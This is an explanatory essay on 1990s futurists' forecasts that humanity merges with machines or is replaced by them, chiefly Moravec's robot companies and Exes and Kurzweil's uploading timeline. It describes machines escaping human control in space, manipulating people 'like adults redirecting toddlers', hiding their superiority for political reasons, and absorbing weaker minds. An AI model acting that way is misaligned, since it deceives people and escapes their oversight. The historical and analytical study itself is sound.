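# Merger or Replacement: Two Endings for Humanity in 1990s Futurism

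## What were the two endings, and who told them?

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a handful of computer scientists, roboticists and science-fiction writers predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence, most of them within about forty years. In their books and essays, they repeatedly described two endings for humanity. In merger, people connect computers to their brains or move their minds into computers altogether, and so become part of whatever intelligence comes to dominate the world. In replacement, the machines take over on their own, and people die out or live on without power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is usually associated with merger and the roboticist Hans Moravec with replacement, although each also described much of the other ending.

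These are the main texts:

- 1988: *Mind Children*, by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The human race ends up "usurped by its own artificial progeny", in a line from organism.earth's collection of Moravec quotations.
- 1993: *Technological Singularity* (1993), by Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, who gave the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Superhuman intelligence ends the human era, and the best hope is that people become their own successors.
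- 1994: *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), by Marvin Minsky, a mathematician and computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People replace their bodies and brains piece by piece until they are machines.
- 1997: *March of the Machines*, by Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England. Machines take control and people face "a life of slavery", as Warwick (1997) put it in *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article that appeared the day after the book.
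- 1999: *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind. People merge with machines through implants and uploading.
- 1999: *Robot*, again by Moravec. Robots succeed us as our heirs.
- 2000: *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. He describes both endings and wants neither.

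### The vocabulary

An ending counts as merger if living people become part of the dominant machine intelligence. It counts as replacement if machines that are not continuations of living people take over, whether or not any humans survive. A robot built from scratch is not a continuation of its builder, even if she thinks of it as her offspring, but a machine that held her mind would be one if the transfer worked as its advocates supposed.

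A neural implant is a device that connects to the brain to restore or extend its abilities. Edge's *The Singularity* gives two medical examples, cochlear implants for deafness and implants for Parkinson's disease. The forecasters expected healthy people to want implants too. According to *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his book, Kurzweil thought most people would have neural implants in the 2020s to sharpen their senses, memory and reasoning.

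Uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind to a computer. Many 1990s writers called it "downloading", as Joy did. The boundary between implants and uploading is not sharp. Minsky imagined people attaching new accessories to the brain, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the nerve bundle that joins the brain's two halves. They would continue until they had replaced every part of the brain, which would amount to uploading.

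Vinge used the word Singularity for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond prediction. He built on I. J. Good's 1965 argument that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Vinge saw four ways this could begin: a computer could "wake up", a large network could wake up together with its users, the link between a person and a computer could become so close that the person counted as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists could improve the brain directly. By contrast, Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* points out that Kurzweil's 1999 book envisions no moment after which events become incomprehensible to present-day minds.

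Intelligence amplification, or IA, is Vinge's term for reaching superhuman intelligence by extending people with computers rather than building a separate artificial mind. The term covers everything from ordinary computer use to direct links into the brain. Vinge thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on probably any written intelligence test, and he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers.

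An unaugmented human has a biological brain and no neural implant. A MOSH, Kurzweil's term for a "Mostly Original Substrate Human", still thinks mainly with biological neurons. An Ex, Moravec's term for an ex-human, is a person who has given up human form and legal standing to become a superintelligent machine. Moravec also used the term for robot companies that had lost their ties to Earth.

### What the authors took for granted

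All of them expected computing power to keep growing exponentially. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) used this growth to predict when machines would match humans. He compared the retina's circuitry with computer-vision programs that do a similar job, and estimated that the retina performs a billion computations per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain, he estimated ten trillion operations per second, roughly the power of ten thousand supercomputers of the time. Machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or about one doubling every two years. On that trend, he expected hardware to match the brain in less than fifty years, and robots to reach human competence between 2030 and 2040.

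In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, to 100 trillion instructions per second. The personal computers of 1999 fell short of that by a factor of a million, but computer power for a given price had been doubling every year in the 1990s. A millionfold gap is about twenty doublings, so it would close in two or three decades. The estimate for the brain could be rough, because a tenfold error would add only three or four doublings.

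Vinge's prediction can tolerate only so much error in the hardware estimates. He reported on an August 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might be ten orders of magnitude, or more than thirty doublings, short. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, the Singularity might never come, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further hardware, and performance would level off.

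Kurzweil answered such worries with a general principle, the "law of accelerating returns". Casti (1999), in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a review of Kurzweil's and Moravec's books for *Nature*, explained that computer technology builds on its own progress, so each fixed gain takes less time than the last. The first million instructions per second took ninety years to reach, and by the late 1990s the next million took a day. When ordinary chips ran out of room, Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, and then DNA and quantum computing, to continue the trend. This forecast extrapolates from past progress and assumes that new technologies will arrive in time, and Casti accepted it rather easily, declaring that all available evidence supported the law. Joy's view is stronger evidence because he designed microprocessors, disliked where the trend led, and had believed until the year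 before he wrote that it might stop around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics changed his mind, and he came to expect that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

The other common belief was that a mind could run on a machine. Vinge wrote that people at the 1992 workshop generally agreed on this, though he acknowledged the well-known objections of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. Minsky argued that copying a brain was manageable because each system in an organism has evolved to be insensitive to most details of the smaller systems beneath it; otherwise brains would not work at all. A copy would therefore need to reproduce only enough of each part's function to preserve its effects on the other parts. Minsky also thought there was little to store. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed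 experiments on memory and found that people retain no more than about two bits per second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held.

Merger by uploading fails without this belief, since a person cannot continue in a machine that is unable to hold a mind like hers, but replacement depends on it much less. Warwick allowed that machines might never think as humans do or be conscious in the human way. He still expected them to take over, because they only needed to be more intelligent.

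### Power and continuity

The labels "merger" and "replacement" combine two questions. The first, about power, is whether the ruling intelligence includes everyone who is left or has other people living under it. The second, about continuity, is whether the rulers began as living people. Any combination of answers is possible.

In one version of replacement, which Joy quoted from *Robot*, robotic industries in a completely free market bid against one another for matter, energy and space until biological humans can no longer afford to live. In Warwick's version, humans survive under machine rule. Andrew (1999), reviewing *In the Mind of the Machine*, a slightly revised edition of *March of the Machines*, described a worst case in which machines exploit humans much as humans have exploited farm and draught animals. Jim Fehlinger (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*,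 quoted the chapter set in 2050, where many humans work as general labourers because they can follow the machines' orders, if very slowly.

Merger divides in the same way. In Casti's summary of Kurzweil, humanity as a whole passes into the machines until there is no clear distinction between the two, though the word MOSH suggests that the merger would be incomplete. Alternatively, only a few people might merge. Moravec warned in 1993 that transformed humans "of arbitrary power and little accountability" might routinely trample the planet unless the law restrained them, and Vinge feared that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

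| | Nobody lives beneath the rulers | Unaugmented people live on without power |
|---|---|---|
| **The rulers began as living people** | Everyone merges: Kurzweil's late twenty-first century, as Casti summarised it | A few uploaded or rebuilt people rule the rest: the transformed humans of Moravec's warning |
| **The rulers did not begin as living people** | People die out: the free market of Moravec's *Robot* | People serve the machines: Warwick's labourers of 2050 |

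The top row is merger and the bottom row is replacement, but a person in the right-hand column might not be able to tell which row she was in. Warwick's labourer and the unaugmented neighbour of one of Moravec's giants are both at the mercy of something far more intelligent than they are. Their rulers differ in ancestry, and perhaps in how they treat people. Life in that column need not be cruel. Vinge's most hopeful future also leaves some people unaltered, and he wanted their successors to treat them kindly, perhaps letting them seem to be the masters.

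The table omits futures in which biological people keep command of the machines. These can also go badly, because a few people could use the machines to rule everyone else without merging with them. Joy found in Kurzweil's book, and reprinted, a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became known as the Unabomber for a campaign of letter bombs. Kaczynski imagined a tiny elite that controls the machines, no longer needs anyone's labour, and may decide to let the mass of humanity die out.

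### Both endings in the same text

Few of these authors fit in only one cell of the table. *Mind Children* describes progeny that usurp humanity, but Rasmus's review of it described transplanted human intelligence that would be free to reinvent itself. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Moravec wrote that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view". Casti found uploading in *Robot* too, where it offers people their best chance of immortality, and remarked that Kurzweil emphasised the same process.

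Minsky rejected the distinction between merger and replacement. After saying that people would make themselves into machines, he asked whether machines would then replace us, and answered that it made little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's phrase, "mind-children". But a child is a different person from its parent, and replacing your own neurons one region at a time is different from building a clever robot. Minsky moves from one to the other in his article without marking the change. He ends by accepting that robots will inherit the earth, and adds that they will be our children.

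Warwick held both endings in a different way, with replacement as the danger and merger as the remedy. In August 1998 he had a glass capsule of electronics placed under the skin of his arm, so that doors opened and lights came on as he walked through his department. The capsule stayed in for nine days and had no connection to his nerves. The next device was to be a collar around the nerve fibres of his arm that would pass signals to a computer and back. He told Salon, in *Professor cyborg* (1999), that he believed in "the doom and gloom", and that people were therefore in "a race against time" to connect machine intelligence to the human brain.

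Later scholars have sometimes put the two endings in sequence. *Cyborg Mind*, a book on the ethics of brain–computer interfaces, reads Kurzweil, Moravec and the artificial-intelligence researcher Hugo de Garis as all expecting humans and machines to merge, beginning a further stage of evolution. In that stage, superintelligent machines would first enhance the people who designed them and eventually replace them.

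## How do robots replace people in Moravec's account, and where does uploading fit?

In Moravec's account, robots replace humanity, but individual people can choose to merge with machines. Anyone may acquire a superhuman mind by giving up their legal standing as a human and leaving Earth. Moravec set out these terms in his 1993 paper *The Age of Robots*, which shares its title and much of its wording with the fifth chapter of *Robot*. He also explained why few of the people who accept them would remain recognisably human for long.

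### The route to robot dominance

Moravec expected general-purpose robots to pass through four generations of about a decade each, comparable to reptiles, mammals, primates and finally people. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*, described how companies would automate from the bottom up, starting with the assembly line, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally management. By around 2040, robots would do every job at least as well as people. Companies would still answer to people, but competition would push their factories and research into space, where minerals and sunlight are plentiful and nobody regulates pollution or safety. A small "seed colony" of robots could build everything else it needed there, including copies of itself. Human control would end when a parent company went out of business and left its space division running unsupervised.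 Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would redesign themselves, compete for matter and energy, and surpass the robots on Earth, until they were tempted to use the planet for their own purposes. He did not think humanity would last long after that, but he told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless", because people would not understand what had happened to them.

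In Moravec's account, the machines that finish off humanity are left over from failed businesses, and no robot servant has to rebel. The companies' founders would have built laws into the machines, but those laws would rarely apply in space, and the machines would keep altering themselves without human voters to direct the changes.

### Staying on Earth

People who stay on Earth remain human and live on a pension. Governments fund it by taxing the robot companies, and they lower the retirement age "towards birth" until nearly everyone receives it. Only humans can vote, so they set the taxes. Moravec thought people would adapt well to idleness, since hunter-gatherers in a good climate could find several days' food in an afternoon. His modern examples were Kuwait, where oil money and foreign labour already did what automation would do, and Switzerland, which he considered comfortable and a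 little dull.

The safety of this arrangement depends on how engineers build the companies' minds. Powerful reasoning modules would make the plans, but much simpler modules would determine which outcomes the company found desirable, and people could write the law into the simpler modules. Moravec compared this to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics and suggested including human rights and perhaps all of corporate law. A company built this way would not want to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, "police" clauses would lead the others to cut off its services or use force against it, and anti-trust clauses would make companies that grew too large split up.

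Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first set, and that the system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people wrote the laws, and that writing them would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

Even if the laws held, it is unclear how much power the vote would give people. Companies competing for customers would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology, and Moravec expected them to steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on *Robot*, reported his suggestion that people might end up with the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve.

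### Why uploaded people have to leave

Moravec would let people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted to go further, or to convert herself into a robot, would have to use what he called a radical escape clause. She would give up police protection, her pension, her vote and the right to live on Earth. In return she would get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there. Moravec added that voters might allow a person to do both by copying herself, altering one version psychologically so that it preferred to stay, and sending a bolder version into space.

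Moravec insisted on exile because he considered a transformed human more dangerous than a robot. Keeping a human enslaved takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, he wrote, but engineers can choose a robot's motives and make it enjoy serving, much as evolution produced the worker castes of social insects. He warned that transformed humans might trample the planet because they would bring motives that nobody designed and would not be bound by the laws built into companies. A complete ban would not solve the problem, because some people would convert themselves in secret, and he expected "very ugly confrontations" when others found out.

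Human instincts, as Moravec describes them, add to the danger. He told Platt that people have "a Stone Age brain", which evolution fitted to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends. In the 1993 paper he suggested that crowded cities might set off old reflexes against overpopulation, the kind that once led strong tribes to drive out or exterminate weaker neighbours. A faithful upload would keep those reflexes in a far more powerful body.

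Moravec's case for exiling uploaded people has two weak points. Robots are safer than uploaded people only if engineers get the built-in laws right, and Moravec admitted that accidents, unforeseen interactions or human malice could produce a rogue robot. He also expected ex-humans to remain decent after they left Earth, since nobody would choose to become a psychopath and a bad reputation would follow an immortal for a very long time. If so, most of them would also be safe neighbours on Earth, and the case for exile rests on the exceptions and on accidents. That may be enough, since one individual could wreck a planet.

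### Among the Exes

The ex-humans would share space with the other Exes, the orphaned company divisions. Ex-humans would be free of mandatory law from the start, while ex-companies would gradually outgrow theirs. As they traded designs with one another, it would become hard, and eventually impossible, to tell which had once been people. Moravec's ending is difficult to classify as merger or replacement because the intelligence that comes to dominate the solar system would descend partly from living people and partly from bankrupt research laboratories.

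Exes would specialise, as species do. Some would defend territory near a planet or the sun, others would leave for the stars, and parasites would evolve to live off the rest. An Ex that failed to keep up with its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning that another would take its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts for its own use. Moravec wrote that this "may be routine for humans who dally too long on slow Earth". The frontier would develop faster than Earth's heavily taxed and regulated economy, so the longer a person waited to leave, the further behind she would be on arrival.

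Moravec saw two options for latecomers. A few might escape the solar system, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others might arrange in advance for an established Ex to absorb them on good terms. He compared this second group to students meeting company recruiters and to Faust taking bids for his soul.

Moravec reused these passages in *Robot* with few changes. In January 2001, Fehlinger posted the book's versions, with page numbers, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological enthusiasts, and most match the 1993 paper almost word for word. Moravec gives more detail about escape in the book, where some ex-humans might spend their severance pay on fast starships and get away because they were "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". The post also quotes a sentence from page 154 about the people who stay behind: "The genteel earthling lifestyle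 cannot last forever." Sooner or later, the passage continues, something from the Ex ecology will come back to bite.

Moravec's own synopsis of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, supports that last quotation. He wrote that people could create "tame" superintelligences to protect and support them, but only "for a while", and that the future belongs to the "wild" ones. Staying on Earth therefore only postpones the danger.

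Moravec also gave reasons to expect a less violent frontier. He expected Exes to settle most conflicts by compromise, joint venture or merger, and trustworthy Exes to find more partners than cheats. He told Platt that robots would rarely go to war, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". These incentives protect Exes of roughly equal strength from one another, but a newcomer from Earth would have little to trade and could put up little resistance, so an established Ex could easily absorb her.

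### What an uploaded mind has to give up

An uploaded person might avoid this fate by improving herself quickly enough. Moravec (1992) explored this possibility in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He imagined that machines had converted most of the inhabited universe into a computer network, where artificial intelligences and uploaded people lived side by side. Everyone had to sell work or inventions for memory and computing time. Those who earned too little shrank and disappeared, or merged with other ventures.

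Moravec thought an uploaded human would be at a disadvantage among artificial intelligences, like someone plodding about in a deep-diving suit among acrobatic dolphins, because her mind would still need a body. People in sensory-deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so an upload would have to simulate a body and its surroundings to stay sane. Moravec estimated that the equivalent of a human brain would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits, and that the body and surroundings might take a thousand times as much. On those figures, nearly all of her storage would go to a simulation that an artificial intelligence could do without. She would also need computing time to translate everything she dealt with into something a human could picture, turning other programs into animals or demons and accounting entries into gold coins.

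To compete, she could start by replacing the full simulation of her body, and the parts of her mind that interpreted its senses, with simpler programs that gave her roughly the same experience. She would still be slower than minds designed for the network. Next, she would buy programs from the artificial intelligences to replace her own innermost ways of thinking. Moravec admired the bodiless mind that would result, but wrote that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

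In Moravec's account, uploading works perfectly, but competition from robots still displaces people. He allowed that a few humans might find a niche selling human-flavoured art. An uploaded person with a guaranteed income could keep her simulated body for as long as the income lasted, but under the escape clause she would have given up her pension when she left.

### Uploading in *Mind Children* and in *Robot*

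In 1988 Moravec presented uploading mainly as a way to avoid dying. In his best-known scene, which *Pattern Identity* places on pages 109 and 110 of *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon removes a patient's brain layer by layer while the patient stays conscious. The surgeon's instruments analyse each layer, and a computer takes over the work of its neurons. By the end the skull is empty and the mind is running in a machine.

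This made it possible to read the book as friendly. Kirkus Reviews (1988) said that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec had opted for symbiosis. It listed robot proxies, computer glasses that would stop their wearers from getting lost, and a sort of immortality through robotic copies of the mind. This summary is odd, because in the book humanity's own progeny usurp it. The reviewer may have thought that people with robotic copies of their minds had not lost to the robots. But even in 1988 Moravec attached a condition to immortality. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he wrote that a mind hoping to live forever "must be prepared to adapt constantly from the inside", whether it began as a person or a machine.

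By 1993 Moravec was treating the same procedure as a security problem. In *The Age of Robots* he recalled the speculation in *Mind Children* about replacing every part of the body and brain, then immediately warned how dangerous the result could be. *Robot* kept uploading as a choice for some people. The article in *The Futurist* mentioned it only at the end, after the long retirement and the robot corporations, as something "some humans" would want. Uploading, which had been a way to escape death, had become a way to leave society.

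The change came from the detailed plan for society that Moravec had added by 1998, with taxes, pensions and voters to protect. Uploaded people threatened that plan. His timetable does not explain the change. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that in 1988 he had expected humanlike performance from a ten-thousand-dollar computer in forty years. Ten years later he again expected it in forty years, but from a thousand-dollar computer.

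### Unease among the Extropians

The Extropians should have been receptive to Moravec. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes them as transhumanists, people who want to overcome human limits through technology, and most of them as radical libertarians too. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Moravec's keynote speech at their first conference, in 1994, was about how robots would inevitably supersede humans. He also published *The Age of Robots* in the conference proceedings, so members had had access to his account of the Exes for nearly seven years when some of them argued about it in January 2001.

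The thread was called "Disquieting transhumanism". Fehlinger had remarked that Moravec painted "some pretty scary pictures", and another member, Samantha Atkins, asked where Moravec had said that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers from Earth. Fehlinger typed out the passages from *Robot* in reply. He supposed that people used to Darwinian thinking would find them unremarkable, and that those who saw themselves as Ayn Rand heroes would expect to survive. For less confident people, he wrote, being "absorbed" was at least as disquieting as taking a job with a really nasty consulting company.

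Atkins answered Fehlinger the same evening. She pointed out that none of the quotations described Exes lurking in orbit to destroy new arrivals, and that Moravec had explicitly left room for contracts and agreements. She thought the situation resembled many periods of human history, when people often stripped others of their assets but usually did not kill them.

Her comparison fails for uploaded minds, although she was right that Moravec did not describe a surprise attack. A person who loses her house and savings still has her body and brain, but an Ex's mind runs on the matter and energy that a rival would seize. Moravec also lists the loser's "useful thoughts" among the things the winner takes.

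Goertzel, who had a different complaint, retold a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social and economic effects of robots. Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but still found the answer hard to reconcile with the benevolent superhumans that Max More, the founder of Extropianism, had promised. A few critics do not show what most Extropians thought, but these critics were sympathetic to uploading and were troubled by how Moravec expected the strong to treat the weak.

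### How many people could it save, and for how long?

Moravec did not say how many people the escape clause would save. He calculated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that the atoms of the solar system, cleverly rearranged, could store 10³⁰ cities of a million people each, so physical room would not limit the number. He also proposed no quota, though voters would have to approve the severance payments. Choice and timing would limit the number. Most people would have a comfortable life on Earth and little reason to hurry away from it, and those who hesitated would face competitors who had been improving themselves for years. He thought that "perhaps a few" of the latecomers would escape. On his assumptions, the option might save a small group who left early and kept up, along with some fugitives in starships.

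The early leavers would survive only by changing. In an essay that one mailing-list contributor quoted with approval, Moravec argued that an immortal cannot stay as it is, because competitors keep raising the standard and force it to change in directions it did not choose. An Ex might still keep a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed while it redesigned everything else, and an ex-human's constitution might preserve her decency. Something of a living person would then survive, though much less than the surgeon's patient in *Mind Children* hoped to keep.

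Flight would not keep the fugitives independent either. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an extract from *The Age of Mind*, a book Moravec was then writing. In the extract, a bubble of cyberspace expands as fast as any warning of its approach and absorbs everything in its path, including "early Exes in outbound starships". The bubble records what it absorbs, so the travellers may live on as simulations without noticing that anything has happened.

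Moravec offered the same afterlife to people who had never left Earth. He told Platt that the machines of the far future could reconstruct human society down to the atom by tracing events backwards, and would do so out of interest in their own origins. If living on in such a simulation counts as survival, people do not need to become Exes to survive. Otherwise, becoming an Ex saves only a few people, and those who keep pace with their rivals eventually stop being human.

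## How do people merge with machines in Kurzweil's forecast, and who is left out?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines without having to leave Earth, unlike Moravec's ex-humans. They begin by wearing computers, then connect them to their brains, and by 2099 most minds have no permanent body. He wrote the forecast as four chapters in the present tense, set in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. After each one, Kurzweil, who stays in 1999, talks with Molly, an invented reader who lives through the whole century. The conversations are playful, and not every line should be read as a prediction. But Molly is the only person whose merger he followed from beginning to end, and in the endnotes he worked out some of the figures she quotes.

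### From jewellery to implants

In Kurzweil's forecast for 2009, people typically have at least a dozen computers on or around their bodies, in clothing, rings and earrings. Some wear glasses with tiny lasers that draw images on the retina. People do most of their routine shopping and booking through software characters. Software lovers exist, but they are "more gamelike than real".

By 2019 the displays fit into contact lenses, and people are beginning to have relationships with software personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers and lovers. These companions have reliable memories and, if their owners like, predictable characters. Molly's twenty-five-year-old nephew, Stephen, avoids real people even in virtual reality, and she says the problem is becoming common. Computers have also started to enter the body. Children have to eat a paste containing millions of microscopic trackers,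 which settle in their cells and let parents see where the children are. Neural implants are still mainly for disabled people. Many deaf people have cochlear implants, but only a few blind people use retinal implants.

By 2029 engineers have perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain. A neural implant, or a computer outside the body, can take over or extend the work of particular brain regions, such as those for long-term memory or visual recognition. These implants do not let anyone download knowledge. Molly needs three years of study before she can sit in on a census commission's meetings, and although her implant feeds her prepared material, she finds learning as tedious as it was in college.

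In *Merging Human and Machine*, a timeline based on the essay behind his keynote at the Siggraph computer-graphics conference, Kurzweil (2000) predicted that the implants would be nanobots, microscopic robots that lodge in the capillaries of the brain. Otherwise, he repeated the book's main claims about 2029 and 2099 almost word for word, including the oddest ones, more than a year after making them.

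In Kurzweil's forecast, people depend on machines well before they can upload their minds into them. In 2029 the law still requires a human to take responsibility for decisions, but machines review every significant decision before it is carried out. Software magistrates decide most questions in court, officially on behalf of a human judge. Hardly anyone works in farming, manufacturing or transport. Kurzweil added that machines generally avoid pressing the point of their superiority "for reasons of political sensitivity". Neural scans in 2029 cover less than half of the brain's regions, so nobody can yet upload a whole mind. He gave a faster schedule in his interview with The Christian Science Monitor, saying that by 2029 a scan would record every detail of a brain that matters to its thinking, and that by 2040 people would routinely have themselves copied this way. Even on that schedule,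 machines run much of society before uploading is common.

### Molly and George

Molly's eventual partner, George, begins as her virtual assistant in 2019 and joins the conversation when she wants him to look up some statistics. She wavers on whether he has feelings. By 2029 she has separated from her husband, Ben, and George is her lover. He has also invented a pattern-recognition method for medical nanobots, but the patent is in Molly's name because he cannot establish a human origin and so has no legal standing. She wants the census to count him.

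By 2099 Molly and George have merged. Kurzweil asks whether this is like the female spider devouring the little male, and Molly corrects him by saying that George is the big spider. She compares his mind to a big solar system. The two share all their knowledge at all times and can separate only their "outer layers", which are roughly their personalities. Molly has kept her old personality for its sentimental value, but her favourites are ones George came up with.

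Molly and George's union is a merger because a living person has become part of a far greater machine intelligence, though most of that intelligence descends from an office assistant. The union resembles the bargain that Moravec's latecomers to space might make with an established Ex, but Kurzweil wrote it as a love story. Molly is happy with it, and she did not face the latecomers' choice between absorption and destruction. But how much of a person remains depends on the relative size of the two minds and on what the smaller one keeps, regardless of the affection between them.

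### Minds that were never people

In the 2099 chapter, Kurzweil wrote that software-based humans vastly outnumber people who still think with biological neurons. Some of these software-based humans are uploaded people, including Molly, whose brain was transferred to software in portions over about a decade. Others are machine intelligences that claim to be human because their designs derive "entirely from these extended models of human intelligence".

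Engineers could make such a model by scanning many brains, working out how the visual regions recognise a face, for example, and then building a faster and larger version. The resulting mind would be based on human brains, but it would not have anyone's memories or continue anyone's life. Similarly, Kurzweil's 1984 synthesizer imitated the sounds of acoustic instruments without any instrument being converted into a synthesizer.

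In the prologue, Kurzweil distinguished a computer holding a scan of one man's brain from computers that do not come from any particular brain. The census commission of 2029 faces the same problem, because some software personalities that claim to have once been a particular person are only imitations. Kurzweil tells Molly that imitations should not count, and that the test should be a full neural scan. The commission also finds software minds hard to count because they can combine or split into several personalities. It requires at least some original neurons, even though some people already do most of their thinking in their implants. Some machines still get themselves counted, partly for fun.

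By 2099 the authorities have stopped counting persons and count calculations instead. Molly's friend Shelby, who always appears as a cow, says she was a cow before someone uploaded and enhanced her, but no one believes her. A stranger would find Molly's own history just as hard to check, because minds can take any form and claim any past.

Kurzweil did not say how many of the software humans had been living people, but his notes allow a rough estimate. He assumed a trillion "virtual persons" in 2099, a hundred times the roughly ten billion people of the early century. If each of those ten billion uploaded once, they would make up 1 per cent of the trillion. Births during the century would raise the figure, but even three times as many uploads would be only 3 per cent. The remaining software minds would have to be extra copies of uploaded people or minds that had never been people. If nearly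 all were copies, the population could still consist of continuations, with each person present a hundred times. But the passage about machine intelligences built entirely from models suggests that many would be new.

Kurzweil's merger story therefore includes replacement, since minds that do not continue any living person could make up most of the population in 2099 while everyone involved calls himself human. In the epilogue, Kurzweil described merger as the joining of a technology-inventing *species* with the computers it created, in which the brain's regions are transferred to the technology one by one until it replaces them. He thought ethical and practical worries would delay this but could not stop it. A species can merge in this sense if its designs survive, but a particular person survives only if someone scans her and the scan counts as her.

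Kurzweil left open whether an uploaded person is the same person as the original. In the prologue he imagined a man whose scan wakes up in a computer, sure that it grew up in Brooklyn, while the original man regards it as an impostor. When he raises the problem with Molly in 2099, she says her side settled it at least twenty years ago. He replies that of course she feels that way, since she is already on the other side. His reply is fair because an accurate copy would be convinced of its identity whether or not it was right. Kurzweil told The Christian Science Monitor that the result of the scan is "that person, or at least a very good copy". If it is only a very good copy, the original Molly died at some point in the century, and the rest of the uploaded minority are also new beings rather than surviving humans.

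### The biological share of computation

Molly says that the world of 2099 performs about 10⁵⁵ calculations a second, leaving quantum computing aside. In a note, Kurzweil explained that he estimated the human brain at roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by about 2020. He assumed that computing power for a given price would then double every year, which is about a thousandfold every ten years, or 10²⁴ over the eight decades to 2099. He also assumed a trillion virtual persons, each with a million dollars' worth of computing.

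| | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| One biological brain | 10¹⁶ |
| Ten billion biological brains | 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ |
| A thousand dollars of computing in 2099 | 10¹⁶ × 10²⁴ = 10⁴⁰ |
| One virtual person, with a million dollars of computing | 10³ × 10⁴⁰ = 10⁴³ |
| A trillion virtual persons | 10¹² × 10⁴³ = 10⁵⁵ |

Ten billion biological brains would therefore supply 10²⁶ out of 10⁵⁵, or one part in 10²⁹. By Kurzweil's figures, the share of the world's computing done by brains falls early, from about 90 per cent in 2019 to about 1 per cent by 2029.

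The inputs are little more than guesses. Kurzweil gave no reason for the trillion persons or the million dollars each, and the doubling has to continue uninterrupted for eighty years. But the conclusion can hold despite large errors. If computing power doubled every two years instead of every year, it would grow by a factor of about 10¹² over the eighty years, and the biological share would be one part in 10¹⁷. If he had underestimated the brain's computing power by ten orders of magnitude, the share would be one part in 10¹⁹.

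Most of the gap comes from how much computing each software mind has, rather than how many there are. They outnumber the ten billion by only a hundred to one, but each has 10²⁷ times the computing of a biological brain. This also matters for people who merge by implant. If a woman kept her whole brain and connected it to as much computing as the average virtual person has, her neurons would do one part in 10²⁷ of her thinking. Although she would have continued without a break and no one would have copied her, nearly all of her mind's activity would take place in the added part.

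These ratios measure computation, not moral worth. A biological person in 2099 could be as happy or as miserable as one in 1999, and she would not matter less because another mind calculated faster. Some of the computation also isn't anyone's thought. According to Molly, the security agencies say that scanning for software viruses uses more than half of the computation on the Web. But the ratios are relevant to what biological people could contribute to science or business in competition with the rest, and Kurzweil was blunt about this. When he works out that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler must be about 150 and on the other side, Molly replies that "anyone doing serious work has to be on the other side".

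### The people who stay behind

Kurzweil expected progress to leave some people behind from the start. In his forecast for 2009, an underclass cannot keep up with the skills employers want, and public assistance and general affluence have "politically neutralized" it. The underclass still exists in 2019, though its members have food and housing. In 2099, the people left behind are those who have not enhanced their minds. This is harder to overcome than a lack of training because it requires changing the brain itself.

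According to the 2099 chapter, people without neural implants cannot converse meaningfully with people who have them. This cuts them off from most other biological humans too, since nearly everyone who still has neurons has added implants. The term MOSH, "Mostly Original Substrate Human", seems to allow for a modest implant, but Molly agrees when Kurzweil takes it to mean "unenhanced".

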